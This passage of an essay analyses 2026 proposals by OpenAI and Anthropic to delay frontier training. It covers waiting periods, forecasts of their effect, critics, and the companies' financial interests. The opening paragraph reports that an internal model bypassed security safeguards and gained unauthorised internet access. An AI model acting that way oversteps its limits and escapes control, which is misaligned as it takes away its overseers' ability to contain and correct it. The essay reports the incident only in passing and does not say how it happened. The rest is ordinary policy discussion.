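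Later that month, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models for a more immediate reason. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that one of the company's internal models had bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI called the pause a "real competitive cost" and complained that it had to make major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards.

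On 30 November both companies went further. Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of training, from November to January. The company wanted better protection against theft of the model and more confidence in its behaviour, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making later models more capable. Work on safety and security could continue during that time, much as Sandberg's principle recommends. Amodei asked for a law setting the waiting period at 60 to 90 days for every leading developer.

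Anthropic's smaller research projects continue during the delay and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The company has moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work, is moving over 100 more employees, and says it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limiting how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each of a series of thresholds, and the limits could rise as confidence grew. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, and has decided to publish its own figures. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, admits that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so outsiders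 cannot easily compare their figures. The race model gives some reason for caution about comparable figures, because they would reveal who was ahead. Publishing them would be safer alongside a binding agreement than as a substitute for one.

### Too little, too much, or impossible to check

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks the companies are doing far too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research goes on, though he thinks this may be slightly too low. If Anthropic kept its 14-day waiting period throughout the coming acceleration, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later. A period of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. These are medians from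 the group's own model, with wide uncertainty, and nobody has been able to test the model on the events it predicts. But the six-week estimate suggests that a pause can delay dangerous capabilities by much less than its own length.

The delay could still be worthwhile if the developer uses it to make the model harder to steal. A thief might use the model with fewer precautions, so better security reduces the danger even if development resumes at full speed.

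Lifland would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. He would resume only if the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei rejects a full pause as neither feasible nor desirable. He says that authoritarian states must not build the technology first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can make it safe. He adds that if Anthropic stopped believing that last point, "we would stop". That promise depends on Anthropic's own estimate of the danger. Even if every developer made the same promise, development would continue until the last of them lost confidence that the technology could be made safe.

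In *Same Song, New Ticker*, the critic who writes the blog Tech Trenches doubts that anyone can check the pause. He points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, and that the company alone decides when it is ready. It also released new models in September and November. He still believes that Anthropic delayed something. The best evidence is the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October, which mentioned a delay of more than a month and warned investors that it might cost them money. A false statement there would carry legal risk.

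Others reject a slowdown altogether. A longer Chinese version of the UA.News report, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, lists Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, among them and describes President Trump as sceptical. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of spreading fear to shape regulation to its own advantage.

### Telling judgement from interest

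Nearly everyone in this argument has money at stake. Nvidia sells the equipment for training AI, so a slowdown would reduce its orders. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by listing its shares eleven days before it announced the delay. The shares rose by 16 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to UA.News. But index funds also had to buy the stock that day, so we can't tell from the rise what investors thought of the essay.

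Anthropic also has business reasons both for and against a delay. It could lose customers and its lead, but each new model is more expensive than the last, and the Semafor editor Reed Albergotti argues that a slowdown would help the laboratories by making their route to profit clearer. Rules can also keep out smaller competitors, much as the margarine ban protected dairies. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that this explains the present campaign, because companies usually capture regulation slowly and out of public view, whereas the public is watching this debate and is wary of the industry.

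Amodei and Lifland disagree about how hard it will be to learn to build superintelligence safely, and they would probably still disagree if neither had anything to gain and both had the same facts. Amodei thinks that the right choices can make the risks very small, and that another year or two would help greatly. Lifland thinks the research will take many years, which is much longer than America's lead over China.

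Huang's case is harder to interpret because his stated view matches his company's financial interest. His opinion is therefore weaker evidence that a slowdown is unnecessary, though he may still be right and sincere. The same is true of a laboratory's prediction that its own safety measures will succeed. Statements against interest deserve more weight. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of gambling with people's lives, and he had no obvious commercial reason to say so.

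Where self-interest is the main obstacle, more argument about the danger will not remove it. The companies are competing for a market (as in the right-hand columns of the earlier table), so each has a reason to go ahead even if it would prefer that they all wait. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, but it has not explained what role the government should play or what should happen to a company that breaks the common rules. Amodei wants a law that would let the authorities block training or release, including Anthropic's own.

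A company may ask for regulation because it sincerely supports a slowdown or because it wants to handicap competitors, so the request alone does not show which. A better sign is whether the company accepts outside checks that could go against it. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and in January they could report whether it had really delayed pretraining and whether the security work was finished when pretraining began.
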